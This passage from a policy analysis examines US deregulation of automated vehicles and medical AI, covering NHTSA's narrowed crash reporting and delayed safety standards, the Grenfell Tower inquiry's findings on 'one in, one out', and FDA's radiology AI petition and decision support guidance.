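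NHTSA now expects 3,704 new Level 2 reports a year, at two hours each. If tow-only crashes made up 8% to 12% of Level 2 reports, bringing them back would add about 320 to 500 reports a year, or 650 to 1,000 hours. At NHTSA's figure of $253 in labour per report, that would cost $80,000 to $130,000 a year, shared among 43 companies. Dropping the tow-only reports removed more useful information than any other cut but accounts for less than a tenth of the hours saved, so NHTSA could have kept them and still claimed a large reduction.

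In NHTSA's defence, its analysts' time is also limited. They spend about 6,600 hours a year screening all the reports, roughly the work of three or four people. Another few hundred reports would add 200 to 350 hours, a real but modest burden for a small office.

### Whether reports have fallen

So far the published counts have risen. *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, analysed Tesla's Level 2 reports after removing duplicates. Tesla reported 476 crashes for January to June 2025 and 826 for the same months of 2026, including a record 207 in May. Nearly all of the earlier period fell under the old, broader reporting triggers, so crashes have probably risen more steeply than these counts.

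Reports on driverless vehicles rose too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 ADS incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, although the new threshold applied for the second half of 2025.

Neither rise shows that the cut was harmless or that the technology is getting worse, because far more cars are using these systems, and over longer distances. An industry association put the total distance driven by American autonomous vehicles at 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Growth that large would hide a cut of 8% or 12%. No one can now count the towed Level 2 cars that went unreported, because the only evidence would be the missing reports. The estimates from before the change are also shaky, because the AP found that the database column for whether a car had been towed was mostly blank.

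The change also made crash data from before and after June 2025 harder to compare. According to a paper from IIHS, the insurers' research institute, differences in reporting are perhaps the greatest obstacle to comparing driverless cars with human drivers, and the 2025 thresholds altered what companies report. Waymo (2025) had to publish notes on how it had applied the new requirements to its safety figures. A researcher who finds fewer minor robotaxi crashes per mile after June 2025 will have to work out how much of the fall comes from the reporting rule.

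### What commenters asked for in 2026

NHTSA needed new approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to keep collecting the reports, so it invited comments in March 2026. It received 14, four from one person. Most supported the order but wanted changes, and NHTSA made none of them.

Some wanted companies to report near misses and cases in which an automated system avoided a crash. NHTSA replied that this would add to the burden, and that it wanted to focus on the kinds of report that had most often informed its investigations. Avride's recall gives some support to both sides. Near-miss records were useful in helping the company understand the fault. NHTSA obtained those records through an investigation, without a standing reporting requirement, but only after Avride's cars had crashed.

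Others objected to the gap for stationary vehicles, because a driverless car that stops abruptly in a traffic lane may cause another car to hit it from behind. NHTSA accepted that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but pointed out that companies must still report the more severe cases and that it also follows complaints and news coverage. It considers "fender bender" reports less likely to be useful. That is reasonable for a single minor collision, but a series of minor rear-end collisions could be the first sign that a fleet brakes without cause, and NHTSA would now see only the costlier ones.

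The most important request was for mileage data. Without it nobody can calculate a crash rate, and the company with the most cars on the road will tend to look the worst. According to Carrier Management, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made this complaint about the old order, because all Tesla's cars have Level 2 systems and so cover more miles than its rivals'. Musk had a point, and the count is also skewed by how carmakers learn of crashes. NHTSA warns that those whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically learn of more crashes, and so report more, than those that rely on customers to tell them. Collecting mileage would have dealt with the first problem, but dropping the tow-away reports leaves the total as hard to interpret as before.

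NHTSA answered that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and was not designed to compare technologies. The agency can request mileage once it opens an investigation. That is a fair answer for finding defects, because the Avride investigation needed a cluster of similar crashes but not a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise accepts that the order is valuable for monitoring, but argues that comparing systems requires exposure data, such as mileage.

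But the government is relaxing other rules because it expects automated driving to prove safe, and regulators cannot test that with crash reports that omit mileage. In June 2026 the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to collect miles driven, fleet sizes and incidents without a crash, such as vehicles freezing in front of emergency crews. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also criticized how Tesla promotes its driver assistance. Tesla counts a crash against the system only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

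A robotaxi company could easily report mileage because it tracks every car it runs. Mileage is harder to collect for Level 2 systems in privately owned cars, some of which cannot send the manufacturer data on when the system was in use. NHTSA could limit its request to companies that already have the data. It can also set separate reporting terms for particular vehicles, as it did in its exemption for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

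NHTSA defended the 30-second window partly by arguing that changing it would make reports harder to compare with earlier ones. That is a good reason to keep a trigger unchanged, but it applied equally to the triggers NHTSA had changed the year before.

Outsiders also want to see more of what companies already report. Firms may claim confidentiality for three parts of the form, including the description of the crash. According to Electrek, Tesla has withheld that description in 99.9% of its 3,763 driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA can still read the withheld text, so its own oversight is unaffected, but independent engineers cannot search it for patterns, as surgeons might have done with staplers. NHTSA says it will keep reviewing confidentiality claims to see whether it can release more.

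### Turning the order into a regulation

NHTSA can easily cut the reporting requirements because they are set by an order. It issued the 2025 version in April, put it into force in June, and did not formally ask for comments on the reduced requirements until March 2026. The order also expires three years after it was issued, so it will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

NHTSA plans to write the order into its permanent regulations, and told commenters that they may be able to raise the changes it had turned down when it proposes the rule. A regulation would not expire, and a later administration that wanted to drop Level 2 reports would have to go through the full repeal procedure. It would also be slower to restore the tow-away trigger if the first version of the regulation leaves it out.

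## Delaying or blocking new safety rules

Agencies take years to write a new safety standard even when nobody is trying to stop them, and a review can slow them further without repealing anything. If the government runs a regulatory budget alongside the review, the agency must remove several old rules for each new one. The staff who would write the new rule also spend their time looking for rules to delete. The clearest account of how this happens comes from the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London. In the United States, NHTSA has moved to postpone several vehicle standards since 2025 and has dropped a proposed programme for driverless cars, and some of its reasons are good.

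### Ten old rules for each new one

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to name at least ten existing ones to repeal. The savings from those repeals must cover the new rule's cost. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the director of the White House budget office gives each agency a cost allowance, which can require the agency to reduce its total regulatory costs. An agency also needs the director's written approval to issue a rule that is missing from the government's published agenda.

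The order covers guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements as well as formal regulations. FDA guidance telling makers of diagnostic software how to test it, for example, could count as a new regulation.

Under the budget office's March 2025 guidance, a final action counts as deregulatory if its total cost is below zero, regardless of how much it saves or how it affects safety. According to Covington (2026), NHTSA gave this label to each of the 14 final rules it published in June 2026. FMCSA, the truck regulator, gave it to a rule that lets drivers stop carrying the operator's manual for their electronic logging device. Some commenters had objected that drivers and inspectors often cannot find the electronic version.

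If ten are needed for each new rule, NHTSA's 14 rules would be enough for one new vehicle standard, but they would hardly offset its cost if it made carmakers buy new sensors. As under the two-for-one order of 2017, removing obsolete text can meet the required number but not the cost limit.

The order has these exceptions:

- Rules on the military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration.
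- Rules on an agency's own organisation, management and staff.
- Rules that the budget director exempts. The director must exempt those that cost the private sector very little, and any that the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks to exempt.
- Cases where a statute requires otherwise, and individual waivers for emergencies and other special circumstances.

The order has no general exception for health or safety. Supporters can reply that a safety agency may ask for a waiver, that Congress can order it to write a rule, and that it must still justify each repeal in court. But an agency that cannot lawfully repeal enough costly rules can most easily stay within its budget by proposing nothing new. Nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed, so the best evidence comes from a case where investigators could question officials under oath and read their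 emails.

### Fire safety guidance before Grenfell

In July 2009 six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in London. When the inquests ended in March 2013, the coroner wrote to the Department for Communities and Local Government about Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting England's fire safety requirements for buildings. She asked for clearer guidance, particularly on how fire spreads over outside walls. The department had made no significant change to the guidance by June 14, 2017, when fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes what happened between the coroner's letter and the Grenfell fire.

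The government had adopted a "one in, one out" policy in January 2011, which let a department bring in a regulation only if it made a compensating reduction elsewhere. It tightened this to one in, two out in 2013 and one in, three out in 2016. The policy also covered guidance if ignoring it could put someone in breach of the law. Officials believed that even rewording guidance to make it clearer would count as a cost, because builders would have to spend time reading the new version.

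In May 2013, officials advised the minister in charge, Eric Pickles, that a full review of the guidance would disrupt the construction industry. They did not offer him the option of quickly revising only the section on outside walls. At the inquiry, Brian Martin, the official mainly responsible for the guidance, accepted that the remark about disruption might have been included to make the advice welcome in a department committed to deregulation. Pickles told the coroner to expect a new edition in 2016 or 2017.

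Work on that edition then had to wait for a deregulatory review of the department's housing standards, prompted by the Red Tape Challenge. The review explicitly excluded safety standards, but it took up much of the building regulations team's time until March 2015, five months longer than planned. A review that excludes safety rules can therefore still delay them if the same people work on both.

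In the summer of 2015, officials merged the fire guidance into a much wider review of building regulations. They hoped to offset any new requirement with a cut elsewhere, so that ministers would be more likely to approve it. The wider programme was due to run until October 2019. Officials did not tell ministers clearly that this broke the timetable given to the coroner, or that lives might depend on meeting it. The department planned a discussion paper as the first public step, but had not published it when Grenfell Tower burned.

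### How far deregulation was to blame

Pickles told the inquiry it was "ludicrous" to think that the deregulation policy applied to building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because he had written letters asking the government's deregulation committees to clear changes to building regulations and criticising the Welsh government for requiring sprinklers in new homes. The department accepted that the policy had left officials feeling unable to propose new regulation.

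The inquiry could therefore show that deregulation shaped what officials wrote and left out. It could not establish whether ministers would have exempted fire safety from the policy, because nobody asked them to. The government granted an exemption only after the fire.

Builders finished refurbishing Grenfell Tower in mid-2016, so even a new edition published in 2017, as Pickles had allowed for, would have come too late to change the choice of cladding. The decision that mattered most for the tower was probably the 2013 decision to carry out a slow, full review instead of quickly revising one section. Officials said they had seen no urgency because they thought a 2006 revision had largely dealt with the coroner's concern. The evidence that deregulation influenced that decision is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the 2015 merger.

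The department was already complacent before the policy existed. Eleven days after the Lakanal House fire, Martin wrote that he did not expect to change the guidance, and the department soon ended its own investigation. The government that introduced "one in, one out" took office ten months later. The inquiry also blamed Martin's defensiveness about the guidance and his colleagues' failure to check his work. The department had no system for tracking coroners' recommendations, and its most senior civil servant from 2015 had never heard of Lakanal House.

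Staffing was another cause. The team had 14 construction professionals in 2006 and five technical specialists in 2015, although its responsibilities had grown. A ban on hiring consultants also prevented it from buying in expertise.

Na'eem (2026), in *Passive Subjects or Custodians of the Free Market*, studied the officials' testimony and gives them more of the blame than their own account does. She argues that officials learned from the government's silence and delay that safety work was a low priority, but that they then used their authority as experts to dismiss warnings. They could have published a short answer to a frequently asked question about cladding without a formal review. She also quotes the government's statement that "one in, one out" was meant to make departments "hesitate to regulate", though the government may not have intended this to affect fire safety.

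Deregulation seems to have worked mainly by making it easy for officials not to act. Those who wanted to revise the guidance expected resistance, and the others had an acceptable reason to wait.

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board made a request somewhat like the coroner's. It reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on Level 2 driver assistance, and recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for these systems. According to Covington, NHTSA had not replied by the middle of the year. A few months without a reply proves little, but a new standard of this kind would fall under the ten-for-one order unless the budget office exempted it.

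### Two more years for automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. Congress ordered a standard for it in 2021, and NHTSA adopted one in 2024. According to NHTSA's summary, the standard would require new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The November 2026 proposal would move the deadline for large carmakers from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline remains law while the agency takes comments.

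In its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year in rear-end crashes and collisions with pedestrians. Reaching those numbers would take many years, because the standard applies only to new cars and older ones stay on the road until people replace them.

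The harm from a two-year delay can still be estimated roughly. Suppose a car lasts 18 years and people drive it about the same distance each year. Once every car on the road complies, each model year accounts for one eighteenth of the 362 lives saved annually, or about 20. The cars from one model year therefore save about 362 lives over 18 years. If carmakers built two model years to the old level of performance, there would be about 724 more deaths and 48,600 more injuries. Only about 40 of those deaths would happen before September 2031, and the rest would follow over nearly two decades as people kept driving those cars.

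That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that no carmaker would meet the standard until it had to. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that about 70% of vehicles had stability control and rear-visibility systems when the agency recommended but did not require them. If 70% of cars met the braking standard voluntarily in the two extra years, the delay would lead to about 217 deaths. The figure would be higher if NHTSA's estimate already allowed for some voluntary adoption.

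About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 already had some form of automatic brakes, so the delay leaves few new cars without them. In 2016, carmakers had promised NHTSA and the insurers' institute IIHS that they would fit low-speed systems. The estimate of 362 lives saved probably mostly reflects the extra benefit of better systems. In 2019, 1,798 people died in rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, and roughly 4,100 pedestrians died after being hit by the front of one. The 362 lives are only about 6% of that total, while IIHS found that existing systems cut rear-end crashes by half and pedestrian crashes by about a quarter.

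The calculation also assumes that carmakers could meet the standard in 2029, which NHTSA now doubts. NHTSA bases its concern about high speeds and low light on preliminary tests of 2025 models. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency is also asking for data on cars that brake when nothing is in the way, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. If carmakers rushed out systems that often braked needlessly, the standard would save fewer lives, and drivers might switch the systems off where they could.

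Two years earlier, NHTSA had written that the technology was mature enough to mandate, reporting that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy, even at higher speeds than its tests then used. Both findings can be true, because many cars can pass some tests while few pass all of them every time. But the 2026 press release gives no pass rates, and NHTSA tested cars built four years before the deadline. The agency cannot wait until 2029 to decide, because carmakers need to settle designs early, but a poor result in 2025 does not show that they would miss the deadline.

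The tests that carmakers find difficult also cover some of the most dangerous conditions. More than three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a pedestrian safety system that works only in daylight would not prevent most of them. This is a reason both to give engineers enough time and to keep pressure on them to finish.

NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for the tests that current systems can pass and postpone only the rest. Its 2023 proposal for the braking rule would have started some pedestrian tests a year after the others. The agency also chose to phase in another postponed standard, on the recorders that store data just before a crash. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reports that carmakers must fit the improved recorders to 25% of vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them by September 2031. A phased deadline for braking would preserve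 some of the benefit while allowing more time for the parts of the technology that need more work.

There is not enough evidence to attribute the braking delay to the ten-for-one order. NHTSA (2024) granted parts of several petitions against the rule in November 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and technical doubts could have led any administration to extend the deadline. However, a later deadline does reduce the costs that an agency has to fit within its allowance.

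### Seat belt reminders and other postponed rules

In early 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring seat belt reminders for passengers in the back seats and stronger reminders for the front. The front-seat requirements were due in September 2026 and the rear-seat ones a year later. Carmakers said this was too little time and that they might have to delay or cancel models. In April 2026 NHTSA moved both dates to September 2028, but it did not cite immature technology as a reason.

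The original rule gave carmakers less than two years to change the front-seat warnings, so their complaint was reasonable. But NHTSA described the extension as relief from "a potential economic disruption" to the car market, according to Covington. Cars sold in the meantime will not need the new warnings. The agency also used an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, so the delay began before the public could comment. It refused most of the industry's other requests, including a change to the visual warnings for driverless vehicles, which it said needed more study.

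NHTSA has also proposed giving makers of heavy vehicles three more years, until September 2030, to start using an updated test for seat belt anchorages. The makers argued that their designs vary more than car designs and stay in use longer.

Some rules had stalled long before the current reviews. In July 2025, FMCSA and NHTSA (2025) withdrew a proposal to require devices that limit the speed of heavy trucks. They had published it in 2016 and never completed it under three presidents. According to *Speed limiter mandate gets the axe*, in the trucking magazine Overdrive, the agencies said they lacked a "sufficiently clear and compelling safety justification" and that their research had significant gaps. Deregulation may explain why they formally dropped the proposal in 2025, but it cannot explain why they had left it unfinished for nine years.

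### The withdrawal of AV STEP

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems on public roads (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*). Companies that joined would have reported to NHTSA and disclosed information to the public, and in return could have received exemptions from vehicle standards. Independent assessors would have helped judge whether a system was safe.

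NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the reasons. The agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of driverless operations, but companies' comments suggested that few would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, wrote that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Commenters also disagreed about the role of the independent assessors and how the programme would fit with state regulation.

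Safety groups disliked the proposal for the opposite reason. The National Safety Council wanted NHTSA to make the programme mandatory, arguing that companies should not be free to run unproven technology on public roads. NHTSA cited such criticism as one reason for withdrawing the proposal, although the groups had asked for a stronger programme and the withdrawal left them without one.

Withdrawing AV STEP removed no protection already in force, so listing it alongside the repeal of a working standard would be misleading. NHTSA lost a possible source of information, and the value of that information depends on how many companies would have joined. If only one or two had, NHTSA would have used scarce staff time on the programme and learned little about the industry.

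Participation would also have depended on what other routes the government offered. NHTSA pointed out that it was already removing barriers in other ways, such as a faster process for granting exemptions. A company that can get an exemption without public disclosure or an outside assessment has little reason to accept either, so the faster process weakened the incentive to join a voluntary programme. The agency could still attach similar conditions to individual exemptions, and it plans to set driving tests for these vehicles.

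In May 2025, NHTSA began 16 "deregulatory actions" in a single day under the executive order. Fifteen proposed changes to existing rules, and one withdrew a pending action. By counting withdrawals as deregulatory actions, an agency can present an abandoned proposal as progress, whether the proposal was a bad idea or merely unfinished.

### Staff cuts as a separate cause

FDA and NHTSA both lost staff in 2025, which could easily look like an effect of the reviews. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that FDA would lose about 3,500 employees. It said medical device reviewers would keep their jobs, but FDA had dismissed some of them in February and recalled a number of them within days. NHTSA also dismissed staff that February, including some who worked on automated driving, and others left later in the year.

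These cuts came from a campaign to shrink the federal workforce, not from a finding that any rule was unnecessary. The February dismissals came seven months before OSTP asked the public which rules hinder AI. If FDA now takes longer to examine a malfunction, or NHTSA takes longer to open an investigation, the cause may be a staff shortage even if the rules are unchanged. Restoring a repealed rule or ending the reviews would not fix a staff shortage.

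The two causes can make each other worse. A team that loses a third of its engineers but still has to produce the same number of deletions will probably drop work on new standards, which take the most engineering. Designing a braking test, for example, takes much more expertise than checking that a paragraph is obsolete. NHTSA could clearly still write rules, since besides its deletions it issued four proposals to adapt standards to driverless cars in the first half of 2026, but its output does not show how much this is happening.

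Comparing different kinds of work would help separate the two causes. A staff shortage should slow nearly everything, including exemptions and deletions that companies want, while a regulatory budget should mainly slow new rules that impose costs. Rules ordered by Congress also have some protection from the ten-for-one requirement. If those rules fall behind schedule as much as the ones an agency chooses to write, staffing is the more likely explanation.

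## Taking medical AI out of premarket review

The simplest way to loosen oversight of medical AI is to let products skip FDA's check before sale. FDA can exempt a type of device from 510(k), the usual form of that check. It can also use guidance to treat a product as falling outside the legal definition of a device, or to promise not to enforce the requirements for it.

In April 2026 FDA took public comments and then refused, in a 16-page decision, to exempt AI software for radiology from premarket review. Three months earlier it had used guidance to free some decision support software and wearables from nearly every device requirement, without first asking for comments on a draft. The freed products are mostly less risky than the ones FDA still regulates. But the guidance lifted more requirements from each product than an exemption would have, and FDA had to give less justification for it.

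### Which duties survive

Section 510(m)(2) of the federal food and drug law lets FDA exempt medium-risk devices from premarket review where other controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, as the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) explains. Congress created the power in 1997 and revised it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which also requires FDA to look for devices to exempt at least every five years. Since 1998, FDA has decided what to exempt by asking, among other things, whether a device type has a history of misleading claims, whether engineers know what makes it work safely, and whether users would readily notice a change that made it worse.

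When a company petitions for an exemption from premarket review, FDA has to publish the petition and take comments. If FDA doesn't answer within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted. An ignored petition, unlike an ignored complaint to OSTP, therefore ends the review requirement.

An exempted product is still a device, so its maker must register with FDA, run a quality system, handle complaints, report injuries and malfunctions, and recall faulty products.

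The Cures Act also removed some software from the definition of a device, and so from FDA's device authority, including clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The decision support exclusion covers only software meant for health professionals, so a program that gives treatment recommendations to patients is still a device. FDA can announce enforcement discretion for products that do meet the definition, meaning that it chooses not to enforce requirements that still legally apply.

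| Duty | Exempt from 510(k) | Enforcement discretion | Outside the device definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA check before sale | No | Not enforced | No |
| Quality system | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Injury and malfunction reports | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Registration with FDA | Yes | Not enforced | No |

With an exemption, FDA gives up the premarket check but still receives the reports that could show whether the check mattered. With either kind of guidance, it loses both the check and the reports. FDA can end enforcement discretion by changing its policy. For software outside the statute's definition of a device, the health secretary can restore oversight by issuing an order after taking comments, but only if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

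### The 2021 proposal

On January 15, 2021, five days before President Trump's first term ended, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to exempt 84 device types from premarket review, including some AI tools for reading medical images. FDA had relaxed its requirements for many of these devices during the pandemic, and the department wanted to make the change permanent. It cited the small number of reports of deaths, injuries or malfunctions for these devices in FDA's public database.

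That reasoning is especially weak for diagnostic software. Suppose a hospital runs 20,000 head scans a year through a tool that moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the queue, and 1,000 of the scans show a bleed. A tool that catches 95% of the bleeds misses 50, and one that catches 85% misses 150. Radiologists still read every scan, so most of the extra 100 patients are diagnosed later than they could have been. Few doctors would consider the delay a malfunction, so the hospital might file no reports on either tool. A new device type will also have few reports because few hospitals have bought it, and the surgical stapler case showed how incomplete the public database could be.

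Under President Biden, the department and FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021. They concluded that counts of adverse event reports alone could not justify the exemptions, because the reports are incomplete and often unverified, and nobody knows how many times each device was used. The department had also neglected the questions FDA normally asks before exempting a device. The AI tools on the list still needed 510(k) clearance.

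### The radiology petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads X-rays and CT scans, asked for a narrower exemption on October 22, 2025. Its petition covered four types of radiology software that detect abnormalities, help diagnose them, or sort scans by urgency. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that, if the petition were granted, a maker with at least one cleared product of this kind could launch similar ones without filing a 510(k). An order granting the petition would have amended the classification rule without ordinary rulemaking.

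The company offered more safeguards than the 2021 proposal had. According to its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, makers would have kept all their other duties as device manufacturers. They would also have had to monitor their products' performance after sale, disclose more about them and train users.

Harrison.ai bases its case on the harm caused by delay. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected American shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It sells software abroad that looks for more than 100 findings on an image, while its nine American clearances cover 13 conditions. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. In a rural hospital where nobody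 reads the night's chest X-rays until morning, a tool that spots an unexpected tumour or collapsed lung could help.

Most commenters opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel architectures and data sources, as well as small changes to existing ones. It added that makers have trained most imaging models only on past data, and that trials following new patients are still scarce.

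FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before it would have taken effect by default. Carey reports the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A company that has built one good detection tool may lack the skills or data to build another for a different disease. Testing whether software finds a lesion also takes different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that a doctor has already found. The petition would have let each maker judge its own product's risk and choose a monitoring plan to match, with no way for FDA to evaluate the plan.

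The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse, because they look at the same images. FDA disagreed. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the software has marked a cancer or a harmless shadow until the patient has had a biopsy. If the software gets worse, individual doctors may see only a few more biopsies that find no cancer.

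FDA reported from its own files that, over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) submission under one product code for this software. In each case its reasons included problems with the performance testing or the results, and many of the makers already had an authorized product of this kind. FDA concluded that a company's past clearance does not predict good evidence in later submissions. Harrison.ai argued instead that if everybody fails at first, the standard may be wrong.

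The figure can't settle the dispute, because a hold is a request for more information, not a refusal. The review mostly delayed makers if they came back with the same software and a better-written file, but it protected patients if they fixed the software or dropped findings the software could not reliably detect. Harrison.ai says FDA doesn't systematically track how often makers cut features from their products in response to its questions. The company wants that count because it suspects useful features are being lost, but the count would also show how many unreliable ones FDA had stopped.

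Harrison.ai also wants FDA to accept different evidence. FDA often asks for a study in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. Such studies are expensive, and the company supports a commenter's proposal to rely mainly on standalone tests, which compare the software's answers with the correct ones. Standalone tests measure the software's accuracy well, but they can't show whether radiologists read worse because they trust the software too much, which is one of the main risks of adding it.

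The denial has not kept new kinds of AI out of the American market. FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey. In September 2026 it cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large general model adapted to particular tasks, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). FDA had also suggested that makers use change control plans, in which they describe software updates in advance and then make them without a new submission. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not change the standard of evidence. It has still kept using FDA's premarket programmes. In late November it announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that software that drafts radiology reports had qualified for one of them. The designation gives a maker closer contact with FDA's reviewers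 but does not allow it to sell the device.

### Decision support software, criterion by criterion

FDA finished its previous guidance on decision support in September 2022, after two drafts and years of comments. It issued the replacement, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in final form on January 6. Anyone could comment afterwards, but FDA warned that it might not act on comments until it next revised the document. It reissued the guidance on January 29 to correct two passages.

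Under the Cures Act, software is not a device if it meets all four criteria in the table. Congress wrote the criteria, but FDA interprets them and could change its interpretation without a new law.

| Criterion | FDA's reading in 2022 | FDA's reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a lab test, or a pattern from a sensor | Repeated measurements are a pattern | Same, but occasional readings, such as vital signs taken at appointments, generally are not |
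| 2. Works from medical information | Information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or the patient | Information used in the patient's care, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Fails if it gives a single answer or a risk score, or supports an urgent decision | A single answer still fails, but FDA won't enforce if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other criteria are met |
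| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Explain the algorithm's logic or methods, its data and its validation | Explain the general approach in as much detail as the user needs, plus the data and validation |

Some of these changes matter little. FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counted as a device in 2022 and still does.

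The change to single answers matters more. FDA (2022) reasoned that doctors who see one answer are more likely to accept it without checking other information than doctors who see a list. This is automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's suggestion. FDA still discusses automation bias in 2026, but only in connection with urgent decisions and how much of the work the software automates. As FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes, FDA has dropped its earlier language about single answers. It cited no new research for the change. Its original evidence was also thin, consisting only of a 2004 aerospace conference paper on automation in urgent decisions.

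The old rule was also easy to get around. A program could escape review by listing two drugs instead of naming the better one, which gave developers a reason to pad their lists.

FDA's published examples of software that it regards as a device give a rough measure of how much its position changed. The 2022 guidance had 34 examples, and the 2026 guidance keeps 32 of them and adds none. None of the 32 fails only the third criterion, so the new enforcement policy does not cover any of them. The change is small on this measure, which supports the view in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA kept its overall approach.

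However, the examples don't show how many products of each type are on sale. In 2022 FDA also said that any program giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. It has since dropped that statement, which covered a lot of software. Now it will not enforce its requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA will still regulate the same program if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data whose relevance nobody has established.

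FDA is willing to leave unregulated a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it will regulate one that predicts heart problems over the next 24 hours. It gives no example of a one-week prediction, so developers have to guess how FDA would treat one. It also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use, although doctors can often choose among several. The developer decides whether its product qualifies and doesn't have to tell FDA.

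Industry lawyers argue that none of this should have needed review. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objected in 2022 that Congress had excluded software that provides "recommendations", which includes software that provides only one. This is a strong reading of the text, although the fourth criterion also requires that doctors not rely mainly on the software. If the lawyers are right, FDA had been claiming power over products that Congress had removed from its authority. FDA still holds that a single answer fails the third criterion, so a later commissioner could resume enforcement.

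The 2022 guidance is also a recent baseline. When it came out, McDermott expected it to bring more decision support products under regulation (*FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, 2022). Some of the review that FDA gave up in 2026 had therefore existed, at least on paper, for little more than three years.

### A cancer drug tool, before and after

One of the two examples missing from the 2026 list is a program that reads a patient's pathologist-confirmed diagnosis and biopsy results and names a specific approved chemotherapy drug. FDA classed it as a device in 2022. It met the first two criteria because it used a pathologist's conclusions and did not analyse the tissue image itself, but it failed the third because it gave a specific treatment instruction. Its maker would therefore have needed FDA's permission to sell it, a quality system, and a procedure for reporting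 malfunctions.

The 2026 guidance lists a very similar program as software that is *not* a device. It uses the diagnosis and confirmed biopsy to tell the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for whom FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The program must follow the current version of the drug's label and meet the fourth criterion by showing the doctor what information it used and how the patient matched the label. A developer that rewrites its program's output in this form no longer has to meet FDA's device requirements.

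The rewriting provides some protection. FDA has already approved the drug and the label, so the program applies a rule that experts have checked. An oncologist can also compare the biopsy report with the label in a few minutes. If the software only matched a coded diagnosis to a table, a premarket review would probably find few problems.

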